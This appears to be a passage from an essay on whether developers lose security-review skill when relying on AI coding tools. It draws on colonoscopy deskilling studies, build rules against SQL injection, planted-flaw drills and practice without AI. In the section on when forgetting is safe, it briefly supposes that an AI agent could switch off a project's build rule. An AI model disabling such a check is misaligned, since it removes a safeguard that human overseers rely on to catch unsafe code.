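Shen and Tamkin tested people learning something new, but the best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres as they looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off at random by date.

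The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Although the dates with and without AI were chosen at random, the two periods being compared were not. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the patients and the pace of work may both have changed. The largest falls were at the two centres that started with the highest rates, so those falls could be partly due to chance.

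Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had the tool. If the AI helped at all, something other than a loss of unaided skill probably lowered the rate in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything that changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% afterwards. The margin of error on that difference is about four percentage points, so a fall of up to five points is still possible.

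When they were studied, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure doctors more than a software company that never stops using it. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

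None of these studies tracked whether developers get worse at finding security flaws as they use AI. The third premise is therefore plausible for newcomers, based on Shen and Tamkin's trial, but much less certain for people who already know how to find them.

### When forgetting is safe

Few programmers today can read assembly, the low-level language closest to the instructions a processor runs. Compilers produce those instructions, and most programmers have lost nothing by never learning to check them. By this reasoning, developers could forget about SQL injection once their tools prevent it.

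The comparison works when the tool's guarantee is stronger than the human check it replaces. A compiler follows fixed rules that people have tested on an enormous number of programs. A programmer checking its output by hand would make far more mistakes than the compiler. Google's rule that query text must be fixed in advance offers a similar guarantee, and the applications that follow it have had no reported SQL injection in over a decade.

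An AI model may avoid a flaw in one task and write it in the next, so using one doesn't guarantee that the flaw is absent. Adding an AI reviewer doesn't guarantee it either. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, found that Copilot's reviewer often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting and commented mostly on things like style and spelling. AI reviewers have improved since then, but they still miss flaws and raise false alarms.

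The earlier example of 1,000 AI-written queries, 160 of them unsafe, shows when a build rule can replace the human check. The rule blocks joined queries unless they use an official exception, and 75% of those that do are unsafe. The reviewer in the table is very good, catching 90% of the unsafe queries they read.

| Protection | Queries a person reads | Unsafe queries left |
|---|---|---|
| Human review only | 1,000 | 16 |
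| Build rule, 2% exceptions | 0 | 15 |
| Build rule, 2% exceptions, all reviewed | 20 | 1.5 |
| Build rule, 20% exceptions | 0 | 150 |
| Build rule, 20% exceptions, all reviewed | 200 | 15 |

When there are few exceptions to the rule, the rule alone works as well as an excellent reviewer who reads everything, so most of the team could safely forget about SQL injection. The rule alone does far worse than that reviewer when there are many exceptions. In both cases, having a knowledgeable person read only the exceptions removes most of the remaining flaws.

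The comparison with assembly also fails when a project has no such rule, as with raw SQL in most Python code, or when an agent can switch the rule off. It doesn't apply to permissions, because no tool can determine who should see which invoice. The fourth premise is therefore false for some old flaws in some projects, but true for much of what AI currently gets wrong.

People who write compilers or investigate attacks still need to know assembly. That precedent supports having fewer people learn about old flaws, but some people still need to.

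### What is worth keeping

Everyone who oversees AI-written code should be able to judge what each user should be allowed to do. This knowledge comes from the business, and people directing agents still practise it when they plan. They also need to check that the code follows their rules. In the profile example, the AI's code didn't enforce the obvious rule that users should edit only their own profiles. An overseer can often find this kind of mistake without reading code, by logging in as one customer and trying to change another's details.

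Whoever audits the tests and tools needs deeper knowledge. In the login example, the textbook SQL injection attack failed against an unsafe program, so an auditor who knew only that attack would have approved the program. The auditor should also occasionally submit a program with a known flaw to confirm that the checks still reject it.

A smaller group should be able to recognise the old vulnerability classes unaided. They would review exceptions, examine old code that the build rules don't cover, and decide which result is right when a scanner and an AI reviewer give different ones. Even Google needs only one part-time engineer to handle query exceptions. A small company might hire someone with these skills for a few days a year.

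Fewer people may be entering the field these specialists come from. The National Student Clearinghouse, which tracks US enrolment, reported that the number of students taking computer science fell in autumn 2026.

Enrolment figures don't record why students chose something else, so the cause is uncertain. A smaller intake doesn't necessarily mean fewer security specialists, because only a small share of graduates become specialists and employers could train more of them. The loss of junior jobs could matter more if people learn from experienced reviewers in those jobs.

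### Planting flaws in code review

A company can plant old flaws in code changes to measure whether its reviewers still recognise them. Suppose it plants 100 SQL injection flaws over a year, along with 100 similar but safe queries. Without the safe queries, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

If the reviewers catch 60 of the planted flaws, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of about 10 points. Suppose they also find 12 real SQL injection flaws in the same year. If real flaws are as hard to spot as planted ones, the code contained about

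12 / 0.6 = 20

real flaws, so the reviewers missed about eight. At catch rates of 50% and 70%, the estimate would be 12 and five.

A smaller drill gives a much less precise estimate. If reviewers catch four of ten planted cross-site scripting flaws, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. A small team would do better to treat such a drill as training and discuss each missed flaw.

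The company also has to stop the planted flaws from reaching customers. One way is to keep a list of the changes that contain them and automatically block those changes from release. The company should run some drills with AI reviewers switched off, because otherwise the result may reflect the AI's skill rather than the human reviewers'.

Planting flaws in code could make reviewers too distrustful. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Some distrust could help developers who accept AI code too readily, but reviewers who expect a planted flaw in every change may waste time on safe code. Telling them roughly how many flaws to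 expect, or running the exercise on a separate copy of the project, would reduce this problem. None of the studies described here tested planted flaws in code review.

### Working without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The equivalent for developers would be regular work without AI. In the Polish study, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the AI tool after it arrived, but their unaided detection rate fell. If the fall was a loss of skill, frequent unaided work didn't prevent it, though the study wasn't designed to test whether it could.

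Coding without AI probably isn't enough to teach developers about old security flaws, because an unsafe query works normally until somebody attacks it. They might learn more by each building a small login page without AI, then swapping pages and trying to break in, which would give them feedback that ordinary programming lacks.

Developers could also keep using AI but ask it to explain the code it writes. The two people who worked this way in Shen and Tamkin's trial had the highest average score, but two people are too few to show that the habit caused the result. A company that adopts it should therefore assign it to a random half of a group of new developers, then test which half finds more planted flaws without AI.
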